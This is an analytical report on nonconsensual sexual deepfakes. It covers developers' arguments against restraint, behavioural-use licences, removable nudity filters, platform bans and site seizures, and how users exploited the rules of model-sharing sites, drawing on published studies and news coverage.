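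Widder and colleagues separate harms that come from faulty code from harms that come from use. Open code is good at exposing the first kind because anyone can read the source. One participant recalled a closed face-swap app whose developer had hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. With a sexual deepfake, though, the program is working as its developers intended, so a reviewer has no bug to find. Even the Open Source Initiative concedes on its podcast page that letting anyone use harmful software for any purpose can cause harm that closed software does not.

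### It will happen anyway

Many participants thought restraint was useless because the original face-swap algorithm had already spread, and people would use another project if theirs disappeared. One leader said the technology would have come about whether or not he had joined the project.

Some participants conceded that stopping work would "delay" development, and a delay would matter to people who would otherwise be targeted in the meantime. The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If the developers of five competing programs each continue because they expect the other four to, all five programs improve, although none of the developers may have wanted that. Widder and colleagues point out that halting the technology would require agreement among volunteers, companies and governments who don't coordinate, so a single project can't stop deepfakes by itself.

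Later events partly support the participants. Restraint by one face-swap project would not have prevented Stable Diffusion, which other people built with different methods. But the technology's arrival doesn't settle whether a particular program should come with a filter. The leaders also apply the argument that "someone else will do it" inconsistently. They refuse to advise people who want to make sexual deepfakes, although a rival forum would. If the argument doesn't justify giving that advice, it doesn't justify leaving out a filter either.

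### Teaching people to doubt

One leader called deepfakes a form of "inoculation", since satire and other harmless fakes teach people not to believe everything they see. Another participant imagined a world in which only a few rich companies had Photoshop. He thought people there would rarely question a doctored photograph because they would hardly ever have seen one.

This may be true of political fakes, although Widder and colleagues report it as an opinion and did not test it. The drawback is that people may also stop believing genuine recordings. One participant feared a time when nobody could trust video evidence. A defender could reply that people ought to check videos against other sources anyway, and that they will learn to do so only if they know how easy faking is.

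Inoculation does little to protect the woman in a sexual deepfake, because the deepfake harms her even when viewers know it is fake. The inoculation argument also doesn't justify rejecting a nudity filter, since the filter would block almost no satire. It is a stronger argument against proposals to restrict the whole technology to a small group.

### Licences that forbid uses

A behavioural-use licence lets people copy and change a work but forbids listed uses. The idea is older than generative AI. Garrett mentions the licence of the JSON software, which requires people to use it "for Good, not Evil" without explaining either word. Ethical Source licences are more specific. Widder's Stack Overflow article describes some that bar companies that break labour laws, and others that forbid uses that violate human rights or help extract fossil fuels. The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* describes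 the adoption of these licences as relatively limited.

Similar terms became much more common in AI. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed them so that developers could share models while prohibiting harmful uses. A volunteer group called Responsible AI Licenses promotes standard versions, known as RAIL. BigScience, a research collaboration, worked with the group on an "open" version for its language model BLOOM. According to OECD's *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License*, users pay nothing and may pass on the model and their own versions of it, but must follow a list of restrictions.

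Stable Diffusion came out under a licence of this type in 2022. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes clauses from the licence for its second version that forbid using the model to defame or harass others, to exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups in harmful ways, or to spread false information to harm someone. Henderson and Lemley think such terms would prohibit NCII, though the clauses they quote don't mention it. Stable Diffusion's developers later changed their acceptable-use policy to forbid NCII, according to *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026).

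McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* that the share of licensed models on Hugging Face under RAIL terms rose from 1 per cent in September 2022 to 24 per cent, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Text-to-image models were the most common type. Much of this growth probably came from people who adapted Stable Diffusion and kept its licence, so it doesn't show that uploaders had thought about misuse. But the four developers the researchers interviewed described a conflict between wanting to share their work and worrying about what people would do with it.

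*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the share of licensed models under RAIL terms in its Hugging Face sample had fallen to 12.1 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent under ordinary open-source licences. The number under RAIL terms had still risen, to roughly 78,000, because the sample had grown to almost 650,000 licensed models. Some developers have switched in both directions. Stable Diffusion, for example, moved from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and back.

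### Who could enforce such a licence

Suppose a man uses Stable Diffusion to make a sexual image of a colleague. He has broken the licence, but she isn't a party to it and probably can't sue him under it. The company that released the model would have to find him and take him to court, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that it would win under American law:

1. A licence gives permission to do something that would otherwise infringe a right, usually copyright.
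2. Model weights are probably not subject to copyright, because they are closer to a functional procedure than to a creative work.
3. If there is no copyright, people may not need the permission, so its conditions lose most of their force.
4. The company could claim instead that the user broke a contract, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it, and some courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright leaves free.

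Someone who gets a model from a friend or an archive site may never have agreed to any terms. Henderson and Lemley found that model makers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought money or a court order to enforce its terms. They didn't think cost explained this, since several of the companies are among the largest in the world, and lawyers might take such cases without a fee. The San Francisco City Attorney came closest by suing the owners of websites that used altered open models to make NCII, but that suit relied on a state business law, not on any model's licence. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described the clauses as untested in court.

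Small developers are even less likely to sue. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* acknowledges that many are volunteers without the means, and that cutting off access to a hosted model is much easier than going to court. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) wondered whether the BigScience licence was meant to stop unethical uses or mostly to express concern about them. The free-software activist Bradley Kuhn had a similar suspicion about proposals for new licence terms against the Russian government after its invasion of Ukraine. In a post excerpted in LWN's *Kuhn*, he argued that such terms would be impossible or pointless to enforce, and would give developers a false sense of having done something.

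Licence restrictions can also get lost when people build programs on a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular Hugging Face models to more than 136,000 GitHub projects that ran them. In 35.5 per cent of the links between models and projects, the project's licence dropped restrictions that were in the model's licence. For models under AI-specific licences, which include behavioural-use licences, projects kept a licence of the same type in only 0.4 per cent of cases. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found a similar drift from restrictive to permissive licences when people adapted one another's models.

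These figures measure licensing paperwork. A project may offer its own code under a permissive licence and download the model from Hugging Face, where the original terms still appear. Jewitt and colleagues note, though, that AI licences commonly require a project to include the original terms, whatever licence covers its own code. People who never see a restriction can't treat it as a norm, so omitting the terms matters even if nobody goes to court.

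The best argument for behavioural-use licences is that they may influence companies. Ehmke told Widder that anonymous users may ignore a licence, but that companies and their lawyers "care very much" about its terms. A film studio or an app company may avoid a model whose licence forbids what it plans to do. Widder compares this to computer security, where no measure stops every attack but some make attacks rarer or more expensive. This is a fair defence of licences in general, but it is weaker for NCII because much of it comes from anonymous individuals.

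The Free Software Foundation rejects "responsible AI" licences. In an April 2026 post quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, its licensing manager called them nonfree and unethical, objecting that they don't require developers to share training data or source code and that they help companies market AI as ethical. A Slashdot reader replied that the foundation's own licences are also full of restrictions. That is true, but those restrictions mostly apply to people who distribute the software and are meant to preserve the next user's freedom. They don't limit private use.

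California has tried to make enforcement a legal duty. Its AI Transparency Act requires makers of AI systems to oblige licensees, by contract, to keep the system's ability to add hidden labels to its output. A maker who learns that a licensee has disabled this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. In July 2026 Kühn reported on the blog of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, that GitHub had joined companies opposing changes to the act, partly because it believed the termination rule conflicted with open-source licensing. Kühn thought there was no conflict. The rule covers labels, not sexual content, and revoking a licence doesn't delete anyone's copy.

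### Filters that anyone can remove

A filter in a downloadable tool is usually a small separate program that scores how likely each picture is to show nudity. If the score is too high, the main program stops or blanks out the picture. Developers can check the pictures a user supplies, the finished result, or both. They can also leave sexual pictures out of the training data, so the model never learns to draw them well.

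A separate filter is easy to remove because the generator works without it. One leader said that someone could "just rip it out again". The participant who thought restrictions would stop many people agreed that very good programmers could get round them. Both can be right, because many misusers may lack the skill to remove a filter. But once one skilled person removes it and posts the result, everyone else only needs to find the altered copy.

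| Restriction | What a skilled misuser has to do | What an unskilled misuser has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Licence clause | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Separate nudity check | Change the code | Find a copy that someone else changed |
| Training data without nudity | Train the model further | Find a model or LoRA that someone else trained |

How much a filter achieves therefore depends on how hard the altered copies are to find, and nobody seems to have measured how many users a filter in a released tool deters. The indirect evidence is mixed. Users of 4chan's Adult Requests board kept asking others for NCII when free tools were available. Many of them evidently couldn't or wouldn't make it themselves, so a small obstacle could deter such people. But they had also found others who would make it for them.

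Phone apps give beginners another, easier way around a filter in an open-source program. Daffalla and colleagues tried to put AI-generated faces onto AI-generated nude bodies in 155 face-swap apps and found that 70 per cent had no technical safeguard against it (80 per cent on Apple's store and 59 per cent on Google's). None of the apps advertised itself as a tool for making nudes. Because users cannot alter the apps' code, a filter would be much harder to remove than one in an open-source program, but most of the makers had not included one.

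Stable Diffusion also shows how much defaults matter. The original release included a check on finished pictures, but the most popular volunteer-written interface left it off unless the user switched it on. Most of its users therefore never had to remove the check, and a different default would presumably have left it running on many of their computers.

### The fork that leaders feared

One leader of the face-swap project predicted that if he built limits into the program, someone would fork it and "everyone would start using the fork", which would have no ethical guidelines or moderators. These predictions aren't equally plausible.

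If a maker added a filter, somebody would probably release a copy without it. Roop, an open-source program that appeared in 2023 and could swap a face using one photograph, shipped with a check meant to block nudity and graphic violence, and other developers published versions without it. It is much less clear that everyone would switch to such a copy. People who make film effects or jokes have little reason to leave over a nudity check unless it keeps rejecting innocent pictures. That can happen, and it would affect some people more than others, since Daffalla and colleagues cite research showing that the accuracy of nudity detectors varies with skin tone and sex.

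A breakaway community may also have its own rules. Unstable Diffusion formed in 2022 around people who wanted to make sexual images with Stable Diffusion, which the model's official channels didn't allow. Its organisers told the news site TechCrunch that they banned sexual images of children and deepfakes of real people. These bans would make sense if members objected to a ban on pornography but still shared some wider norms about consent. It is unclear how well the moderators enforced the rules, and there seems to be no independent count of what they removed.

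The group also found that some restrictions cost money to undo. The developers of the second version of Stable Diffusion had filtered sexual images out of its training data, so users had no separate check to switch off. In December 2022 Unstable Diffusion started a Kickstarter campaign to pay for training its own models. Backers pledged more than $56,000 before Kickstarter suspended the campaign, despite the group's rule against deepfakes. Kickstarter's chief executive mainly cited artists whose work developers had used without permission when he explained the company's thinking on AI, though he also mentioned projects that might put people at risk of harm. The group then asked supporters for money directly.

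The leader's forecast also assumes that the project would lose people it would otherwise influence. Most people who left over a nudity filter would be people the project already bans from its chat server, and a rival program with a welcoming forum existed before there was any filter, so losing them would do the project little harm. It is harder to decide how difficult the filter should be to remove. If users can turn it off in a menu, nobody needs a fork, but it will stop hardly anyone. If it is difficult to remove, it will hinder more beginners and give someone a better reason to publish a version without it.

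## Banning a community: the deepfakes subreddit and what followed

Maintainers can refuse advice, choose a licence or add a filter, but only a forum's host can close it. Reddit closed r/deepfakes on 7 February 2018, and a replacement was running eight days later. Critics of such bans expect displacement, meaning that the banned activity moves elsewhere instead of declining. The deepfakes ban is a fair test of this because researchers have counted posts from before and after it, although the videos people make are much harder to count.

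### Two months on Reddit

The subreddit appeared in late 2017. Timmerman and colleagues recovered much of it from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts. Their records run from 14 December 2017 to the ban and contain 1,256 threads. The archive counted about 10,000 comments on these threads, but the researchers could collect the text of only about 4,600. About 1,500 accounts appear in the records, fewer than one in fifty of the forum's 90,000 subscribers. The true share who posted was higher, because the archive lacks the last weeks of comments, but most subscribers probably only read the forum.

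One of the researchers read the threads and sorted them by topic. Technical problems, such as errors in the software, accounted for 49.2 per cent. Another 17.6 per cent were requests, or discussions of whom to fake and whose body to use. Only 4.2 per cent shared finished deepfakes, but this figure is probably too low, because Reddit or the posters had deleted an unknown number of posts before the archive could copy them.

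Ethics drew the longest discussions, with 27 threads averaging 31 comments each. The 13 threads on the law averaged 14, and the forum as a whole averaged about eight. So members had not yet agreed on a misuse norm, or even on whether they needed one. Timmerman and colleagues also counted 52 threads about the forum itself, including its rules, but do not report what rules the moderators had set.

Reddit closed r/deepfakes and similar forums such as r/CelebFakes under public pressure, according to Ding and colleagues. At the same time, it updated its site-wide rules against "involuntary pornography" and against sexual or suggestive content involving minors. The word "involuntary" made consent the test, and since members of r/deepfakes had mostly targeted celebrities, Reddit evidently didn't accept fame as a substitute for consent. Twitter and Discord removed deepfake communities in the same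 period.

The ban removed the forum but not the face-swap code, which stayed on GitHub, outside Reddit's control. Anyone could still download it or contribute improvements there.

### A quieter forum with a busier market

The oldest post on the MrDeepFakes forum dates from 15 February 2018. Timmerman and colleagues collected the text of its public threads up to August 2021, about 5,200 threads and more than 20,000 replies from almost 4,000 accounts. From January 2020 the forum settled at an average of 724.5 posts a month, with monthly totals between 550 and 953. The researchers put that average at about 9.5 per cent of the subreddit's activity in January 2018, its busiest month.

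Dividing 724.5 by 0.095 gives a peak of roughly 7,600 posts in January. That fits the subreddit's total of about 11,300 threads and comments over eight weeks, of which January would account for two-thirds.

By these numbers, the conversation shrank by nine-tenths. That drop cannot all be credited to the ban, because press coverage peaked in January 2018 and many subscribers might have lost interest by the summer even if Reddit had done nothing. Nobody can say how many posts r/deepfakes would have had in 2020. The researchers also left out Discord servers and a Telegram group used mainly by Russian speakers, where some of the discussion had moved.

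There is some direct evidence that the bans shrank the community. In August 2018 a member complained on MrDeepFakes that it had lost many of its people in the wave of bans, and feared that adult deepfakes wouldn't survive another blow. Adult deepfakes did survive, and by the time the site closed it had about seven times as many users as the subreddit had had subscribers. This growth doesn't prove that the ban failed, because the software improved greatly in those years and a registered user of a video site isn't the same thing as a subscriber to a forum. The ban plausibly scattered an audience in 2018, when the tools were hard to use, but it probably had little influence on how many people wanted sexual deepfakes five years later.

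The ban may have changed what kind of community survived. On r/deepfakes the researchers found only 14 posts offering to pay for a deepfake, about seven a month. In August 2021 alone, MrDeepFakes members started 70 threads in the section for paid requests. Visible paid commissions had risen tenfold, even though conversation had fallen to a tenth of its peak. Timmerman and colleagues attribute this to the site's independence and its orderly layout, which gave the trade a permanent place. Some of this trade might have developed on Reddit too, but only if Reddit had allowed it.

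There was less debate as trade grew. The general discussion section of MrDeepFakes received 826 replies in three and a half years, while the 27 ethics threads on r/deepfakes had drawn about 840 comments in two months. Perhaps the people who objected to sexual deepfakes didn't follow the others to a site devoted to them, or perhaps many of the Reddit critics were outsiders who had read about the forum in the news. In either case, a newcomer to MrDeepFakes would have met less disagreement and more easily concluded that everyone approved.

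### Distrust of other platforms

Timmerman and colleagues think the bans had a drawback that activity figures don't show. In the discussion threads, members assumed that any deepfake community outside MrDeepFakes would eventually be closed. One predicted that a Discord server would be banned "even if it's SFW", meaning free of sexual content. In June 2021 some members couldn't reach MrDeepFakes from home. One spent hours on the phone before his internet provider admitted that it blocked some sites for security reasons, and he decided to pay for software to get around the block.

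The distrust extended to reporters and researchers. Community leaders urged caution with the press. When the research team posted an offer to pay for interviews, more than 250 people viewed it, two replied and one gave an interview.

This affected people who had no interest in pornography, because the usual routes for beginners led to MrDeepFakes. The researchers sampled 30 YouTube tutorials on making deepfakes and found that more than half linked straight to the GitHub pages of DeepFaceLab or its sister program for live video. DeepFaceLab's page at the time linked to MrDeepFakes eight times. Stack Overflow, where programmers normally ask technical questions, had only 15 about DeepFaceLab, six of them answered. Someone who wanted to put himself into a film scene could therefore easily end up on a forum where 98.5 per cent of requests were for pornography. When one member said that he made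 ordinary film swaps and wanted to copy the actor's voice as well, another reminded him that he was on a pornography site.

Timmerman and colleagues call the episode a cautionary tale about closing a whole community at once, including its technical help. They recommend a separate, well-regulated place to learn, where film-effects professionals would teach.

Timmerman and colleagues' evidence comes from people who stayed on MrDeepFakes. Hobbyists who moved to r/SFWdeepfakes, a subreddit for non-sexual deepfakes, or who gave up the hobby, do not appear in its threads. The site was also not the only source of help, since the face-swap project that Widder and colleagues studied had a busy chat server. Members may have been mistaken about their options, or may have preferred the forum with the most complete guide and used the bans to explain their choice. Timmerman and colleagues call for research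 into why people brought technical questions to MrDeepFakes that r/SFWdeepfakes would have accepted.

A narrower ban that removed the videos and requests but kept the technical threads would probably not have been better either. Much of the technical advice on r/deepfakes presumably went to people making sexual videos. To turn them away, Reddit would have needed moderators as committed as the face-swap project's leaders, and it would have had to recruit those moderators from the subreddit's own members. So the study makes a good case for giving hobbyists somewhere else to go, but a weaker one for keeping the subreddit open.

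### What happened after other bans

Reddit had banned communities before, and two studies of its bans reached different conclusions because they looked in different places. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) studied the 2015 bans of r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking fat people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. They listed hateful words typical of the two forums and searched more than 100 million Reddit posts and comments for them. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of the hateful words by at least 80 per cent, and use of those words did not rise significantly in the subreddits they moved to.

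Data from Reddit alone can't show what users did after they left the site. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two banned communities, r/The_Donald (supporters of Donald Trump) and r/Incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate), to the websites their members had built. Posts, active users and newcomers fell significantly in both communities after the move. But the language of former r/The_Donald members showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before.

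MrDeepFakes looks like the second pair of cases, with fewer people posting and more of the activity focused on harm. But most of the harm in a hate forum comes from what members write, so a 90% drop in posting removes a lot of it, while in a deepfake forum a few people do most of the damage. If the few hundred main uploaders to a site like MrDeepFakes moved together, a ban could drive away nearly all of its audience and change little for the women in the videos.

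Independent sites can also lose the companies they rely on for services. *Bad Gateway*, a report on extremist websites by the ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, found that a site's popularity can drop immediately when these companies withdraw. Recovery may take a long time, particularly if the withdrawal is unexpected, and sometimes never comes. Rebuilding a forum or live video service independently costs more and draws a smaller audience.

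### The closure of MrDeepFakes

On 5 May 2025, MrDeepFakes blamed its closure on the loss of a supplier and of data. WUSF's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), an American public radio report, reproduces the notice from the site's home page. In it, the site did not name the supplier or give the supplier's reasons.

Other explanations have circulated. One is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the US House of Representatives had passed a week earlier, on 28 April, and which the president had promised to sign. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, connects the closure with an investigation by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* and the research group Bellingcat. These explanations are compatible, since a new law or awkward questions from reporters might well lead a supplier to drop a customer. The lost data may have mattered as much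 as the lost supplier, because a site with good backups can usually rent servers from someone else.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* tested whether the new law and the closure together reduced activity elsewhere. The researchers, one of whom led the 2021 study of r/The_Donald and r/Incels, collected weekly posts from 4chan and two unnamed pornographic sites between November 2024 and September 2025. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the two events. For each deepfake section, they combined the figures for other kinds of pornography on the same site, weighted to best match the deepfake section's past figures. They then extended this combination past 28 April and compared it with the actual figures.

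To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted that one. If a deepfake section ranked first, it had diverged from its estimate more sharply than any of the others.

| Section | Average weekly posts compared with the estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan's Adult Requests board | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
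| Site B, AI-generated | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |

None of the five shows a significant fall, and three show a clear rise. The researchers conclude that pressure on one site mostly moves activity to others. They found no sign that the three sites were removing material.

The figures don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. Site A began to exceed its estimate in mid-March, weeks before the House voted, so the closure of MrDeepFakes can't have started the rise. The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the law, or reacting to a British deadline on 16 March for sites to assess their illegal content. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, and its boards may not all have recovered at the same speed. With only ten sections to compare, even a first-place result for 4chan has a one-in-ten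 chance of being luck. Site B's AI-generated section presumably includes pictures of people who don't exist.

The tools were also improving fast in 2025. Better image and video models would have increased the number of deepfakes without increasing other pornography, so the estimated effect of the law and the closure would include the difference.

Much of the rise probably came from people who had not been uploading to MrDeepFakes. Site A gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, or about 2,550 over the 23 weeks after the vote, although someone who returned after a two-month break could count twice. MrDeepFakes had only 1,880 uploaders in late 2023, so even if all of them had moved to Site A, they wouldn't account for the whole increase. Some of the newcomers may have been former viewers who started posting, and others had probably never used MrDeepFakes, but the researchers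 counted accounts on each site and did not follow people between sites.

Their claim that each of the three sites saw more activity in a year than MrDeepFakes did in its whole existence needs similar care. The MrDeepFakes figure comes from Han and colleagues' count, which ended eighteen months before the site closed and consists largely of videos, whereas a post on 4chan may be a single line of text.

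The study shows that neither the announcement of a federal law nor the loss of the best-known site produced a visible decline on three large sites within five months. It tests the effect of the announcement more than that of enforcement, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act did not require platforms to remove images until May 2026.

Evidence from other kinds of service is thinner. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten leading "nudifier" websites, which make people in photographs appear naked, had more than 10 million visits in October 2025. That was 4 per cent more than six months earlier, just before MrDeepFakes closed, which suggests that the closure neither sent many users to these sites nor led to a general decline in their use. On Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work that prohibits such services, Dawoud et al. (2026) found roughly 600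 listings for sexual AI images. Three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025, compared with 28 per cent in ordinary AI categories. Some may have come from MrDeepFakes, but only 1.4 per cent of the listings explicitly asked for photographs of a specific person, so most of this trade may differ from the trade on MrDeepFakes.

### Seizing the addresses

In June 2026, the US Justice Department and Homeland Security Investigations obtained warrants for two domain names, CFake and SOCFake, and redirected visitors to a law-enforcement notice. Prosecutors called this the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The act makes it a crime to publish sexual forgeries of identifiable adults without their consent if the publisher intends or causes harm, and it lets the government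 confiscate property used in the crime.

French police, acting on evidence from Italy, arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice whom they accuse of helping to run CFake. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, and 200,000 user accounts. In its terms, CFake had invited any upset celebrity to get in touch, then asked why she felt disadvantaged when nearly every other famous woman was there too. This repeats the argument from fame, but uses the number of victims as the excuse.

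On 14 September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of twelve more sites, which his office believed to be the largest seizure of its kind. He relied on a 2023 New York law and said his office could act against any site that people can open in Manhattan. Cole reports an investigation into the people who ran and used the sites but mentions no arrests. Arrests may matter more than seizures, because operators who are still free and have kept their files can register a new domain name in minutes.

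Seized sites can also remain visible in search results. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) found 47 records from one seized domain still on Google more than a month after the seizure. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched about 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and for 26 members they found search records from domains that no longer worked. Anyone who looks up one of these politicians can still see her name beside that of a pornographic site. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result for a domain as soon as the authorities seize it.

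The same search found "gateway" pages for 22 members. These pages put a politician's biography or official portrait next to a link to a nudifier app, and seizures don't easily reach them. A gateway page need not contain any sexual image, so it can fall outside a rule about removing sexual images. Shultz's claim that makers of deepfakes have moved into the shadows since the closures and seizures may be true of forums, but gateway pages appear in ordinary search results.

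### The companies behind the sites

If losing one supplier helped to end MrDeepFakes, withdrawing service might help to close other sites too. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale studied the suppliers of such sites in *The Backbone of Abuse* (*Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, 2026). They gathered 400 web addresses through keyword searches and alerts between 5 February and 19 March 2026, and found 88 sites that hosted AI-generated NCII, 38 of them dedicated to it. They then used public web-analysis tools to identify the companies supplying each site.

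Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, lists five dominant suppliers: Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton Mail. The detailed counts for the 38 dedicated sites appear in Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026):

| Service | Main supplier | Share of the suppliers identified |
|---|---|---|
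| Hosting | Cloudflare | 33 of 43 |
| Directing a typed address to the site | Cloudflare | 34 of 39 |
| Advertising | Google | 20 of 40 |
| Email | Proton Mail | 6 of 19 |
| Software for managing pages | WordPress | 24 of 27 |

The totals differ because a site can have several suppliers of one service and no visible supplier of another. Google had also issued security certificates for 31 of the 38 sites, and Namecheap had registered 13 of their domain names.

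The hosting figure probably overstates Cloudflare's role as a host. Its best-known service relays traffic between visitors and a site whose files may be stored on another company's servers, and outside tools often detect only Cloudflare. If Cloudflare withdrew, such a site would lose speed and protection from attack but keep its files. Operators could also replace an email provider in an afternoon. The company that stores the videos has the most power over a site but is the hardest to identify from outside.

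The companies disagree about their responsibilities. Google told Cole that it couldn't investigate without the names of the sites, and that it blocks advertising on pages that carry such images. A WordPress spokesperson answered that WordPress is free software which anyone may use for any purpose, and that its makers have no access to sites that run it. This is Freedom 0 again and a fair reply about the software, but Farid pointed out that WordPress.com, run by a related company, does host millions of sites. Cloudflare did not reply, though it can cut off sites when it accepts that it must. Its transparency report for the first half of 2025 lists 1,475 domains that it stopped serving over child sexual abuse material and, in a separate category, no voluntary terminations.

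The researchers found 34 of the 38 sites in the first two pages of Google's results, but they searched for words from the sites' names, which someone looking up a victim wouldn't know.

### Does removal only move the problem?

Ding and colleagues compare the fight against NCII to whack-a-mole, the fairground game in which a mole pops up from one hole as soon as the player hits another. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

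1. People who make and spread NCII rely on eleven kinds of technology, which play five roles.
2. Most interventions remove one item of one kind, such as a forum, an app or an image.
3. Everything else keeps working, so users soon find or build a replacement.
4. Separate removals therefore shift the activity, and only a coordinated approach is likely to reduce it.

Their favourite examples are r/deepfakes, which was replaced by MrDeepFakes, and DeepNude, an early undressing program. A copy of DeepNude's code appeared on GitHub after its makers withdrew it. The map of eleven technologies helps to show what remained after each removal.

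| Role and technologies | Reddit's ban, 2018 | Closure of MrDeepFakes, 2025 | Domain seizures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation: training data, models, apps | Code stayed on GitHub | Shared picture collections went offline; programs unaffected | Unaffected |
| Distribution: public sites and private channels | One forum gone | The best-known video site gone | Fourteen sites lost their addresses |
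| Discovery: creators' communities, search engines, advertising, app stores | Members regrouped within eight days | The main forum gone | Search results for one seized site lasted over a month |
| Infrastructure: developer platforms, service providers | No supplier acted against the code | One supplier withdrew | Authorities redirected the domain names |
| Payment: card companies, cryptocurrency | Almost no trade to stop | A marketplace gone | Unknown |

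The 2018 ban fits the argument well. It removed a community, left the programs alone, and had a direct successor within days.

The closure of MrDeepFakes fits less neatly. Ding and colleagues treat it as a success because one company's decision removed both a video archive and a community of makers, and they think service providers could shut down nudifier apps in the same way. Their case for coordination therefore leaves room for single removals that affect several roles at once. The closure also produced no obvious successor. Sites A and B already had more contributors than MrDeepFakes, so its users didn't need to build a new site. Removing the archive was itself a gain for the thousands of women in its videos, at least where nobody had kept copies to repost.

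A ban that moves a community can still weaken it. The forum might keep only a tenth of its conversation, and a beginner who can't find the new forum may never learn to make a deepfake, although fewer beginners need a forum now. But the community that re-forms may be more commercial and hear fewer objections, as MrDeepFakes did. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how much people still need each other's help to use the tools.

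Laws against other trades have had similar results. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* reports that two big sex advertising sites closed within weeks of two American laws passed in 2018 against sex trafficking, but advertisements and visits to offshore sites had risen significantly within months.

Ding and colleagues recommend a shared database that would track all eleven technologies over time, because without one nobody can tell whether activity has declined or moved elsewhere. They also favour acting against the tools that make the images. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued over 16 nudifier websites, ten of which have since closed. Indicator's figures for October 2025 suggest that customers of the closed sites had little trouble finding others. Six of the ten leading sites it tracked let visitors log in with a Google account, and Meta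 had run more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools that year.

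## Civitai: how a model-sharing site's rules changed and how users responded

Civitai lost its card payment processor in May 2025, the month MrDeepFakes closed. It stayed open by changing its rules. The biggest change was a ban on models of real people, which users had recently been uploading at more than 2,000 a month. By July, some of those users had reuploaded thousands of the deleted models elsewhere.

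### Models, Buzz and bounties

Civitai is a site where users upload and download models, post the pictures they make and comment on them. They can also run models in Civitai's own generator without a powerful computer, but this costs Buzz, the site's virtual currency. Users can buy Buzz at 1,000 to the dollar or earn it from one another. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) report in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* that the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024.

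Civitai introduced bounties in October 2023. A user describes what they want, attaches example images, sets a deadline and offers Buzz. Other users submit entries, and the requester picks one or more winners. Ghosh and her co-authors found that 84 per cent of the bounties they collected had ended with an award.

About 62 per cent of bounties were for LoRAs and 30 per cent for images. Someone who pays for an image of an actress gets one picture, but a LoRA of her is a tool that lets anyone with the file make as many as they like.

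### A rule about pictures

Until 2025, Civitai banned showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context" and let anyone ask it to remove their likeness. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the ban applied to the pictures displayed on the site. An uploader could publish a LoRA of an actress as long as the example images showed her clothed, and people who downloaded it could then make sexual images of her on their own computers.

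Bounties gave users a reason to exploit this gap. Suppose a user offered 5,000 Buzz for a LoRA of a singer and attached ordinary press photographs. The winner would earn Buzz, the requester would get the LoRA, and Civitai would have sold the Buzz that paid for it, all without anyone posting a sexual picture. Civitai also paid its most successful creators from a pool that rose and fell with the previous month's revenue, so they gained when the site sold more Buzz.

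Civitai was stricter about children, banning photorealistic depictions of minors. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make such images. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built for child sexual abuse material and removing between five and ten such models a month. Moderators could evidently act against types of models as well as types of images when the rules required it.

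### What the Oxford researchers counted

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute set out to count the publicly downloadable models of real people, starting with every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each.

They then looked more closely at two families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for adapted versions and excluded those with few downloads, which left 15,349. They read each one's name and description to judge whether it was meant to depict an identifiable person.

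| | Stable Diffusion versions depicting a real person | Flux versions depicting a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 799 of 7,119 (11 per cent) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35 per cent) |
| Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 (0.3 per cent) | 186 of 1,286 (14 per cent) |

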